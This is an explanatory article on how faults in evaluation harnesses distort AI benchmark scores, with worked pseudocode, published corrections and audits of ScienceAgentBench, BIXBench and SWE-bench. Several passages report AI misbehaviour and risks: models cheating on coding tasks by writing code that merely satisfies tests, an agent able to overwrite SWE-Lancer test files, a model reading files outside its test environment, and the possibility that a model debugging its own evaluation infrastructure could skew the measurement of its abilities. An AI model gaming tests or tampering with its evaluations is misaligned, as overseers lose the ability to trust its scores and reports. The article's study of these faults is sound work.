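# Human review of AI-written evaluation code and its limits at scale

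## What an evaluation harness contains and why people are asked to read it

An evaluation harness is the software that runs an AI model on a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score. AI companies publish these scores in the documents that accompany a new model, and they use some of them to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. A fault in the harness can therefore make a model look more or less capable than it is.

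AI systems now write much of this software. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person reads the code before anyone relies on it. This practice began when people also wrote the code, and the volume of code has since grown. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into production at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic says the number of code changes accepted per day has grown more than tenfold.

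The word "harness" is used for two kinds of software. An agent harness, or scaffold, lets a model act by passing its commands to tools and returning the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, which runs the whole test from start to finish. Here, "harness" alone means the evaluation harness.

### One task from instruction to score

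A small invented harness will serve as the running example. Its task is to write a program that reads a table of sales and prints the average order value. The task specification is the instruction the model receives, with the files and limits that go with it:

```
task = {
    instruction: "Write summarize.py. Given the path of a CSV file, it
                  prints the mean of the 'amount' column, rounded to two
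                  decimal places. Skip rows where 'amount' is blank.",
    files:       ["sales.csv"],
    time_limit:  10 minutes
}
```

The harness then builds an environment, the isolated computer in which the model works:

```
function new_environment(task):
    box = start_clean_container()
    copy task.files into box
    return box
```

Each attempt should start from a clean environment because leftovers from earlier attempts can distort the results. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history those attempts had left behind. Leftovers can also make many attempts fail together, for instance by using up the memory.

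Next the model makes its attempt, which engineers call a trial:

```
function run_trial(model, task):
    box = new_environment(task)
    until model stops or task.time_limit passes:
        command = model.next_command(task.instruction, box.history)
        box.execute(command)
    return box
```

The grader decides whether the attempt passes. This one runs the model's program on a second table that the model has never seen and compares the output with that of the reference solution, the program that the task's author holds to be correct:

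```
function grade(box):
    copy "hidden.csv" into box          # amounts: 40.00, 47.30, 57.00
    printed = box.run("python summarize.py hidden.csv")
    return strip(printed) == "48.10"    # output of reference solution
```

These few lines look reasonable, but they contain two faults. Suppose the model's program uses Python's ordinary rounding function and prints 48.1, without the final zero. The value is right and the instruction required only rounding, but the grader compares text, so it rejects a correct attempt. This is called a false fail. Now suppose another program ignores the last sentence of the instruction and counts blank amounts as zero. The hidden table has no blank amounts, so the program prints 48.10 and the grader accepts a wrong attempt, which is called a false pass. One extra row with a blank amount would have exposed the error, because the program would then have printed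 about 36. A careful reader can see the cause of the false fail in the last line of the grader, but the false pass is caused by a row missing from a data file, which a reader of the code may never open.

Aggregation turns the single verdicts into a reported number:

```
function report(model, tasks):
    verdicts = []
    for each task in tasks:
        repeat 5 times:
            try:
                box = run_trial(model, task)
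                add task.grade(box) to verdicts
            on error:
                continue
    return count(true verdicts) / length(verdicts)
```

Repetition is normal, because a model's output varies from run to run. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, most scores in the summary are averages over five trials. The figure for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, averages 25, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0 the company ran 89 tasks 15 times each, 1,335 trials in all. (A system card is the document in which a company describes a model's tests and risks.)

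An average is only one way to combine verdicts. If a model passes the sales task in three trials out of five, its average is 60%. It scores 100% under pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts, and 0% under pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored roughly 100% on Cybench, a security benchmark, with thirty attempts allowed, and 66% on another, CyberGym, with one attempt, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

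The aggregation code above is also faulty because it skips every run that raises an error. Its author presumably meant the "on error" branch for broken machines, where skipping the run is defensible, but a program that crashes while the grader is running it also raises an error. If 300 of 500 trials pass, 150 print a wrong answer and 50 crash, the harness divides 300 by 450 and reports 67% instead of the correct 60%.

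Every task uses this function and the two that build the environment and run the trial. The instruction and the hidden table affect only one task.

### Why the faults stay hidden

In code review, someone other than the author reads a code change before the team accepts it. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the author wants to add or remove. The reviewer approves it, asks for changes or rejects it.

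At Anthropic, dedicated teams own the core of the evaluation software, while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. The company's guide also urges firms to let product managers and salespeople use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make tasks and submit them as pull requests. There is a good case for this because those people know best what a successful answer looks like, but they may be unable to read the graders they submit. When that happens, the reviewer is the first person to read the grader and may be the only one.

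When reviewers miss a bug in ordinary product code, users can still expose it, for example by complaining that a page won't load or that they were charged twice. An evaluation harness produces a percentage for people who ran the test because they didn't know the answer, and both 60% and 67% look plausible to them. Extreme scores do attract attention. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. But an error of a few points in the middle of the range doesn't stand out.

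Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, nearly passed on a misleading evaluation result, according to *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, the software vendor Arize's write-up of a talk he gave. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test, and he thought the result worth sending to the company's researchers. He first read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each trial, and saw that the newer model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to help it avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the defect. Arize gives no corrected figure, so the case does not show how large such errors usually are. He found the error by reading what the model did before turning to the code.

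A score changed much more on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, which was believable for a hard benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", a fault similar to the missing zero in the sales example. The researcher also found ambiguous instructions and tasks with random results that no one could reproduce exactly. After the repairs, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic reports the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from each.

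Some evaluation errors make it into published results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, corrects results from earlier cards. Gray Swan, an outside firm, had tested Claude models against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, both with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning a model can do before it answers. The runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had actually used it. The test software had left the thinking setting blank, and on the newest models a blank setting had come to mean "on". The tests still ran, and the tables looked normal. Code review would have been unlikely to catch this, because the change was in Anthropic's interface and the results could become wrong without any change to the harness.

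A smaller correction concerns BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a March 2026 revision of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detection method found three more solutions reached in an unintended way. The company marked those three as wrong. For the version in which several agents work together, it found eleven such cases, removed the leaked material and ran the problems again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The changes are trivial, but the two scores now rest on different rules for the same kind of fault, and only someone who reads the change log would know it.

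Neither Anthropic nor Arize attributes any of the faulty code in these cases to an AI, so the cases are evidence about harnesses in general. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* concludes that a harness is ordinary software and needs its own tests. That is sensible, but a test written by someone who has misread the task will repeat the misreading.

### The Opus 4.6 statement on evaluation integrity

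Direct evidence about harness code that an AI has changed is scarcer, and the plainest statement comes from a developer. In section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 card, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure" (February 2026), Anthropic discloses that its staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively through Claude Code to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating the model, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use that role to influence the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic also warns that as models improve and schedules stay short, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, would make this more likely.

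OpenAI follows the practice too. In the same month, its *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* described how the team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and diagnose test results and evaluations.

Anthropic judged that the risk with Opus 4.6 was not significant. Its reasons were that models trained under its current standard practices are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and that it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but the section does not name them.

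Both reasons concern only sabotage, but none of the faults in the sales harness requires bad intent. A well-behaved model hurrying to fix a failing run could write the "on error" branch in good faith, and a tired reviewer could approve it. In its later alignment risk report for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic also deliberately excludes "honest mistakes" from the threats it considers.

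The second reason has a further weakness, even as an answer to sabotage. The evidence that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals came from evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had helped to repair the evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model argues separately that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the alignment assessment, partly because it has limited reliability on complex tasks. That argument has some force against a scheming model, but the same unreliability makes ordinary bugs more likely, so somebody ought to read the model's changes to a complex harness.

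Later cards mostly add incidents rather than detail about the practice. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it discovered oversights late in the evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and that it is not confident it has identified all such issues. It does not trace the oversights to harness code. The September card has no section on evaluation integrity under time pressure. In that card, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent cases of worrying model behaviour, including a model reading files outside its test environment. It also now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic now has somewhat less confidence in the models' goals, which the February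 argument relied on.

The assurance therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the usual proposal is that a person reads the code. The value of that proposal depends on what the person must read and how many of the faults a competent reviewer will find in an afternoon. A fault can lie in the instruction, the environment, the grader, the aggregation, or a data file whose contents don't appear in the code.

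## Grading and aggregation code, where one fault changes many scores

In the sales harness, each task has its own grader, but many benchmarks run every attempt through the same grading program. Any harness that reports a single number also has aggregation code. This shared code is usually short and affects every result, so it is a sensible place for a human reviewer to start. How much a fault in it changes a score depends partly on the model being tested.

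### How grading errors change a score

Let p be the share of attempts that a model truly gets right. The grader accepts a share a of the wrong attempts (the false-pass rate) and rejects a share b of the correct ones (the false-fail rate). Correct attempts then add p(1 − b) to the reported score, wrong attempts add (1 − p)a, and the observed score s is the sum:

s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a grader marks 10% of wrong attempts as correct (a = 0.10) and 5% of correct attempts as wrong (b = 0.05), a model that gets 60% of its attempts right scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 61%. A successor that gets 90% right scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 86.5%. The reported gain is therefore 25.5 points, 4.5 less than the real gain of 30.

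Subtracting p from both sides gives the error in the score:

s − p = a(1 − p) − bp

False passes raise the score in proportion to the wrong attempts, and false fails lower it in proportion to the correct ones. If the grader passes a fraction a of wrong attempts and fails a fraction b of correct ones, the two effects cancel when the model's true score is p = a/(a + b). With a at 10% and b at 5%, that is two thirds. A model at that level gets the right score even though the grader misjudges one attempt in fifteen, so a team that compares the grader's average with a human average on that model will find no error. The same grader overstates the scores of weaker models and understates those of stronger ones. A model that solves nothing scores 10%, and a perfect one scores 95%.

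In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled, so the reported rate moved by only four percentage points. The net figure limits the error in the average but is little help in judging whether any single verdict is right.

When a grader's error rates a and b are the same for two models, it shrinks the gap between their scores by the factor 1 − a − b (0.85 in the example) and keeps their order. But models make different mistakes, and a grader misses some kinds more often than others, so the order can change. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches (proposed code fixes) that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents, and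 the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the runner-up took the lead even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%.

That "one in five" is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, whereas the false-pass rate a is measured over all wrong patches. If the strengthened tests are right and false fails are negligible, the old tests accepted about 44% of the leader's wrong patches and 35% of the runner-up's. That difference was enough to reverse a lead of 1.4 points. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model wrote the added tests, and some of them may reject correct patches.

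The same algebra applies when one model answers under two prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags made-up claims about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of 288 responses, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, a more insistent prompt raised the rate of made-up claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer. According to the reference rater, the increase was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Each prompt's error rate rests on a few dozen responses, and the reference rater was itself a language model, so the results show that the scorer and the rater disagreed, but not which was correct.

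It is possible to run the formula backwards. Solving for p gives

p = (s − a)/(1 − a − b)

which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests. It recovers 60% from the reported 61%. The difficulty is that someone has to measure a and b on a sample with trustworthy labels, and any error in those estimates grows when divided by a small number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − a − b is small. When Crayton applied it to another pair of prompts, the corrected difference was 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. In the recommender study, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue came out below zero. Repairing the grader is usually the better use of the effort.

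### Assertions that never ran

In the formula's worst case, a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 for every value of p, and the score looks perfect but contains no information about the model. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found almost exactly this case in released research code.

Farrag was repeating a study by Jin and Chen, who had asked language models whether short programs met their written requirements. Jin and Chen reported that models rejected many more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Their released data pairs a supposedly correct program with a buggy one for each requirement, using small programming tasks from HumanEval, QuixBugs and Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Farrag ran the programs to check the labels before rerunning the experiment with six newer models.

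The tests for MBPP contained assertions, lines that raise an error when a result is wrong. A simplified version, for a task that asks for an average, looks like this:

```python
test = """
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([10, 20]) == 15
    assert candidate([7]) == 7
    assert candidate([1, 2, 6]) == 3
"""

def verify(program, test):
    try:
        exec(program + test, {})
    except Exception:
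        return False
    return True
```

Python stores the function defined by `def check` but doesn't run the lines inside until something calls it, and nothing here does. The `exec` line therefore finishes without an error, and `verify` returns True for any program that loads. Adding `check(average)` after the test fixes this.

The released verification step did not call the assertions, so it accepted 252 buggy MBPP programs along with all 533 correct ones. Most of the other buggy programs failed to compile. When Farrag called the assertions, 507 correct programs and no buggy ones passed.

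A reviewer could easily approve this code, because reviewers mostly look for incorrect lines and the fault here is a missing one, the call to the tests. The assertions are present and correct, and the verification function visibly runs the test code and catches failures. Someone reading either the test data or the verification code will assume that the call is in the other. The other two collections in the same release do call their tests, so a reader who had checked one of them would have some reason to trust the third. The grader also accepts all 533 reference solutions, which makes it seem to work, but running it on one known-wrong answer would have exposed the fault.

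Grading code that calls the tests can still pass buggy programs. On QuixBugs, 35 of the 40 buggy programs passed the released tests, probably because the hidden check is empty for 34 of the tasks. On HumanEval, 12 of 164 did.

Farrag reports how often the models rejected programs labelled correct, under several scoring methods:

| Scoring | What it covers | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
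| Original study | Released Python programs, Jin and Chen's five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Original scoring, repeated | The same Python programs, Farrag's six models | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Audited labels | 424 programs labelled correct, in Python and Java | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Adjudicated labels | Correct programs within a revised set of 961, in Python and Java | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop is from the first row to the second. The models, their settings and the date all changed between those rows, but the scoring did not, so the uncalled assertions did not cause the drop. The third row uses better labels, but it also adds Java programs and a stricter reading of the models' answers.

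The fourth row differs from the third mainly in its labels. Farrag tested the disputed programs against their written requirements and found that 79 of the 424 labelled correct failed on valid inputs. Of the 406 rejections that came with a usable fix, 285 were of programs that Farrag later found defective, so the models' verdicts were right in those cases, though not always for the right reason. This relabelling involves judgement, and the last row may be slightly too low because Farrag looked hardest at the programs that models had rejected. If the 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits, such as integer overflow, are counted as correct, the final figure rises from 5.9% to 8.7%.

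So the missing call did not create the study's main result, but it damaged a second experiment. Jin and Chen built a filter that used the tests to overturn mistaken rejections. With the tests as released, the filter wrongly cleared 19 buggy programs that the models had correctly rejected. With the assertions called, it wrongly cleared 11. The eight programs cleared only with the released tests were all from MBPP.

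Farrag found two further faults in the shared code. The first was in the verdict parser, which takes the first YES or NO anywhere in a model's reply. Farrag's stricter parser requires the verdict to be on its own line, so it misses the verdict in a reply that begins "NO." and continues on the same line. The two parsers gave different results for only 28 of 30,597 replies. When a language model read those 28, its reading matched the strict parser's in 13 cases and the original's in 11. The average effect of the richer prompt changed little (5.4 points with one parser, 5.1 with the other), but for one of the six models the increase fell from 3.8 points to 2.4, and its interval then included zero.

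The timing fault did more harm. The original code counted the time needed to start a process against the program's time limit, and it could look for a result before it had arrived. This made many correct programs fail their own tests on Farrag's busy Windows machine. The false-fail rate b thus depended on how busy the computer was, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice by reading the code. Two people could run identical code on identical programs and get different scores.

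Farrag's own harness needed repairs too. In the pilot, one wrong function name made it report that no HumanEval program could be loaded. A later internal review found that the harness had shown models incorrect test results for 389 of the 1,036 audited programs, and Farrag repeated the affected requests. All of this is research code for short, self-contained functions, and it is unknown whether an AI wrote any of it.

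### Faults in widely used benchmarks

A faulty parser can do more damage when many tasks depend on it. SWE-bench runs a project's tests and reads the results from a text log, using hand-written parsers that average 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers often failed when a log entry ran over two lines. In one case, the parser took a comment, "Regression for #9362", for the name of a test. A corrected parser changed the recorded test lists for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and nearly 55% in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300. Far fewer verdicts changed, since a misnamed test often doesn't affect the outcome, but the old parsers had accepted 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

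OpenAI had already paid 93 professional developers to review the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, checking whether each description was clear and each test was fair. They did not review the parser, although it was used for hundreds of the tasks they approved.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, took a broader look. They wrote a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, for example shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the ability under test. Seven had graders whose verdicts did not reliably match success. All ten had gaps in how they reported their results. The largest score errors were these:

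| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench | An agent passes by listing every possible answer | 40 points too high |
| τ-bench | An agent passes impossible tasks by doing nothing | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
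| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, so the grader looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Loose text matching, and an AI judge that accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

These numbers measure different things. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are what a trivial or cheating agent could score, and they don't show that any published result was wrong by that much. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that an AI system had actually produced, and the OSWorld figure comes from running a leading agent. The τ-bench result is still embarrassing, because an agent that returned nothing scored 38% on its airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o, then a strong model, scored 35%.

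SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive, but anyone can list the files in such an archive and overwrite them without the password. An agent could replace the tests with `assert 1 == 1` and pass everything. A reviewer reading quickly would probably miss this fault, because the password looks like a sensible precaution. To catch it, they would need to know how ZIP archives work as well as what the code is meant to do.

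This audit's evidence comes from published research benchmarks, not AI-written harnesses. Its selection also favoured popular benchmarks, which have had more outside readers than a company's internal harness is likely to get.

### From verdicts to a reported number

A score can be wrong even when every verdict is correct. Suppose a harness has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and a model attempts each once. It passes 60 of the short tasks and gives wrong answers on the other 20. On the long tasks, it passes 6, gives 4 wrong answers and runs out of time on 8. The last 2 have no verdict because the grading machine crashed. When the team reruns those two, one passes and one fails.

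The sensible score is 67%, counting timeouts as failures. Other rules give other numbers from the same attempts:

| Rule in the aggregation code | Calculation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts fail, lost verdicts get a rerun | 67/100 | 67.0% |
| Drop timeouts and lost verdicts | 66/90 | 73.3% |
| Count lost verdicts as passes | 68/100 | 68.0% |
| Rerun every failure once and keep any success (suppose 10 of the 33 then pass) | 77/100 | 77.0% |
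| Divide by 120 because 20 unused tasks are still on the list | 67/120 | 55.8% |
| Average the rates for short tasks (75%) and long tasks (35%) | (75 + 35)/2 | 55.0% |

The last rule is valid for a score that gives the 20 long tasks as much weight as the 80 short ones, and it misleads only readers who take that score for the share of tasks passed. Dividing by 120 lowers every model's score in the same proportion and so keeps their order, but the other wrong rules can change a ranking. A second model that passes 70 tasks, fails 30 and never runs out of time should beat the first by three points, but it loses by three if the harness drops timeouts.

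Scores depend on whether a failed run is blamed on the agent or on the infrastructure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes software for running many benchmarks in one format. Its team reruns an attempt after a provider outage, a container that would not start or a garbled reply from an AI judge, but not when the agent ran out of time, refused the task or submitted a program that made the grader hang. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) also counts timeouts as failures and removes infrastructure failures from both the numerator and the denominator. However, it counts an attempt as a failure if the harness finishes but cannot export the agent's patch. This stricter rule avoids inflating the score but may blame the agent for the harness's fault.

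Reruns are easy to misuse by accident. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up software, reports 768 scored runs for its eight main agents and lists 427 others that did not count. Of those, 215 failed because a model provider's interface kept returning errors. Another 65 were complete and eligible but were left out because only the three most recent runs per task counted. The selection was based on completion times and run status, not scores. If someone had picked the three best runs instead, the scores would have been biased upward, and readers could not have told from the table. A reviewer can check for this fairly quickly by finding the line that triggers a rerun and seeing whether its condition includes the verdict.

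Errors from the choice of denominator are smaller and harder to spot. *StopLoss* (2026), a study of agents that learn when to give up, excludes runs that got no verdict because the infrastructure or grader failed, but still divides by the original number of tasks to get solve rates. One model had 261 usable runs out of 266 and 132 successes, so its solve rate is 49.6% by this rule and 50.6% if the denominator omits the missing runs. Either rule is defensible if the paper states it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) removes 17 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, mostly because their tests need internet access that the harness blocks. It uses the same 483 tasks for every run, so its scores are comparable with one another. A model that solves 400 of them scores 82.8%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 80.0% to 83.4%.

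In the more worrying cases, the harness loses information before anyone can choose a rule. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) lists the defects its team found in its own scoring. One task's official test script stopped at the first failure, so most of the tests never ran. In another case, one hanging test made the harness lose all the remaining tests in the same process. Another task's environment lacked pytest, the program that runs the tests, and every snapshot from its ten runs scored zero. The team rescored 42 runs and 294 snapshots.

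A fault that wrongly passes runs is harder to catch than one that scores them all zero. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, the code that detects aborted runs looked for second-round failures under first-round filenames, so it missed 16 runs that had aborted at a usage quota and they were counted as clean. The main scorer, in a neighbouring file, already guarded against this kind of error. The study also re-measured a ratio of running times because the numerator covered a whole stage and the denominator covered only part of an interval.

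Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a fault in their 3,700-line harness caused by a mismatch in a default value between its Python client and its Go server. Either program would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who read it alone. The default replaced the real verdict whenever a script failed, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the fault, and the pair found it only by searching the database.

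Averages over unequal groups deserve the same attention. The 533 MBPP pairs in Farrag's study cover only 91 different requirements, and 8 defective programs appear a total of 46 times in the released data. Gilda and Gilda cite earlier work on classifying toxic text, where weighting categories by frequency gave a score of 88.76% and weighting them equally gave 67.98%. They also ranked 54 models on a public leaderboard, first by average and then by each model's worst result, and the two top fives had no model in common. They prefer the worst result for safety-critical uses, which makes sense when any one failure would be serious. On this leaderboard, however, a model's lowest score tends to come from a translation test with its own scale, so the second ranking largely reflects translation ability.

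Some aggregation code fits a curve instead of taking an average. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The fitting code contained a term that penalised steep curves, which METR (2026) explains was a mistake. It tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, exaggerating the difference. The correction in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The error was smaller than METR's stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction, but it raised the horizons of all the strongest models. The penalty is still in the code, but the setting that controls its strength was changed from 10 to 100,000, which leaves it with no practical effect. A reviewer would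 have seen the fault only as one plausible constant. The public log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the repair in a single line.

### What happens after a correction

Repairing a fault includes correcting any wrong scores that have already been reported. When Anthropic improved its detection of unintended solutions to BrowseComp problems, it also revised the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It marked nine more answers wrong and lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration and left the weaker ones with scores from the older, more lenient check, so the best configuration's advantage may be slightly larger than reported.

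A more serious correction appears in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave the models coding tasks with no honest solution, for example because a test contained a bug, and measured how often they cheated by writing code that merely satisfied the tests. With an added instruction not to cheat, Anthropic first reported rates of 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The corrected rates are 19% and 7%, which reverses the order of the two models. The company published the right figures in a later document on August 5 and corrected the card on September 2. Anthropic's footnote refers to "an error" without giving the cause, so the fault could have been in the classifier, in the aggregation or in copying a number into a table.

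The text beneath the corrected table still describes the old result. It reports that Opus 4 performed best under the added instruction and suggests that this model may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. It also reports that cheating fell more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4, whereas the corrected table shows reductions of about 2.7-fold and 7.3-fold.

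## Task specifications and their agreement with the grader

A fault in a task specification affects only one task, but a benchmark can contain hundreds of specifications, and reading one without its grader reveals little. The false fail in the sales harness, for example, comes from a mismatch between an instruction and a grader that each look reasonable alone. It is also unclear which to fix, since the team could change the instruction to require two printed decimals or change the grader to compare numbers.

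Most of the evidence on such mismatches comes from benchmarks that people wrote and other people reviewed.

### Twelve defects in ScienceAgentBench

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) contains 102 programming tasks in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geography and psychology, adapted from the code of 44 published papers. Nine graduate students prepared the tasks. For each one, they adapted the paper's code into a reference solution, then wrote a grading script, and wrote the instruction last. Nine subject experts, including professors, then reviewed every task, and the team revised 41 instructions and dropped three tasks on their advice. In a final round, the students checked tasks that others had prepared and ran the programs to reproduce the results. They refined 29 more tasks and dropped another as a result.

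*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the finished benchmark with a tool called BenchGuard, which is essentially one long prompt plus a few simple automatic checks. The prompt gives a language model all four parts of a task together: the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and the environment configuration. The model works out what output the instruction requires, checks each part against that, merges duplicate findings and cites the conflicting lines. The tool found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

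BenchGuard sorts defects into four categories with 14 kinds between them:

| Part at fault | Kinds of defect | Confirmed in ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Missing information, contradiction with another part, impossible as written | 7 |
| Reference solution | Wrong method, wrong data, wrong output format | 4 |
| Grader | Checks something else, rejects valid formats, wrong tolerance, ignores randomness, AI judge tied to one approach | 1 |
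| Environment | Missing packages, wrong file paths, insufficient resources | 0 |

The counts in the last column depend partly on a labelling rule. When a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the prompt directs the model to assign it to the instruction. Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *D3-Gym*, published a corrected version of ScienceAgentBench on behalf of its original team. They changed the instruction in nine of the twelve tasks and the reference solution or its stored result in the other three. In four of the twelve, they changed a different part from the one BenchGuard had labelled as defective.

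In one defective task, the instruction named `ecg_1000hz.csv`, a heart recording, as the file to analyse, but the reference solution opened `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The instruction looks normal on its own, and a student who reran the reference solution would have seen it succeed, because the program never reads the instruction. The experts saw both parts, but the question on their review form was whether the instruction gave an accurate high-level description of the program, and a wrong file name hardly affects the answer.

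In the other example, the instruction asked for an ordered list of drugs, with one SMILES string per line. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as text, so ethanol, for instance, is `CCO`. The grader searched each line for a drug's ordinary name, such as "Foscarnet". A model that ranked the drugs correctly and wrote them in SMILES would therefore fail, while one that wrote names instead could pass. The experts had little chance of catching this because the materials Chen and colleagues list as shown to them are the instruction, a description of the data, the reference solution and a scoring rubric, but not the grading script.

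Correcting the tasks changed the scores only slightly. With the revised instructions, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 rose from 44.1% to 45.1%, and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2 rose from 43.1% to 45.1%, gains of one and two tasks out of 102. Some of the defective tasks were probably too hard for the models anyway, and in others a model could guess what the author had meant.

Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard with five different models. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of the 12 defects exactly, and each of the others identified 7. The same auditing process had discovered these 12 defects, so the figures compare the models with one another but do not measure what share of all the benchmark's defects a model detects. If the benchmark contained another 20 defects that no model detected, Opus 4.6 would still score 10 out of 12. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 12 a "confirmed-discovery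 set".

### BIXBench, where experts had already found the faults

BIXBench provides a better measurement. Domain experts had re-reviewed 50 of its 205 bioinformatics questions and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 separate issues and checked how many BenchGuard would find. For 20 of the 24 (83.3%), at least one of the five models identified the issue exactly. The best single model identified 13.

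Two facts call for some caution about the 83.3%. A language model decided whether each finding matched an expert's revision. The team checked the exact matches by hand, but two other models doing the same job credited 19 and 17 issues instead of 20. Also, the revised questions come from Phylo, a company where several of BenchGuard's creators work, though the team says the experts revised them independently of the tool.

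Of the 24 issues, 21 were in the instruction, where information was missing or ambiguous. One task was to find which genes differed in activity between patients and a control group. The reference solution adjusted for the patients' sex, which changes the answer, although the question did not mention this adjustment. A bioinformatician could defend either analysis, but the benchmark accepts only the adjusted one.

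The experts and the models missed different faults. In one task, the reference solution silently discarded two samples, KL3 and WL3, although the question was about all the significant genes and didn't mention discarding data. All five models flagged this, but the expert review had not. No model flagged that the phrase "frequency ratio" in another question had more than one meaning. Anyone who compares the question with the code can spot the missing samples, but recognizing the ambiguity requires knowing how people in the field use the term.

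The five-model audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, and 272 matched none of the experts' issues. The team sorted through those 272 in a little under an hour and found five likely faults that the experts had missed. At these prices, a team will spend far more on the person who reads the findings than on the models.

### OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench

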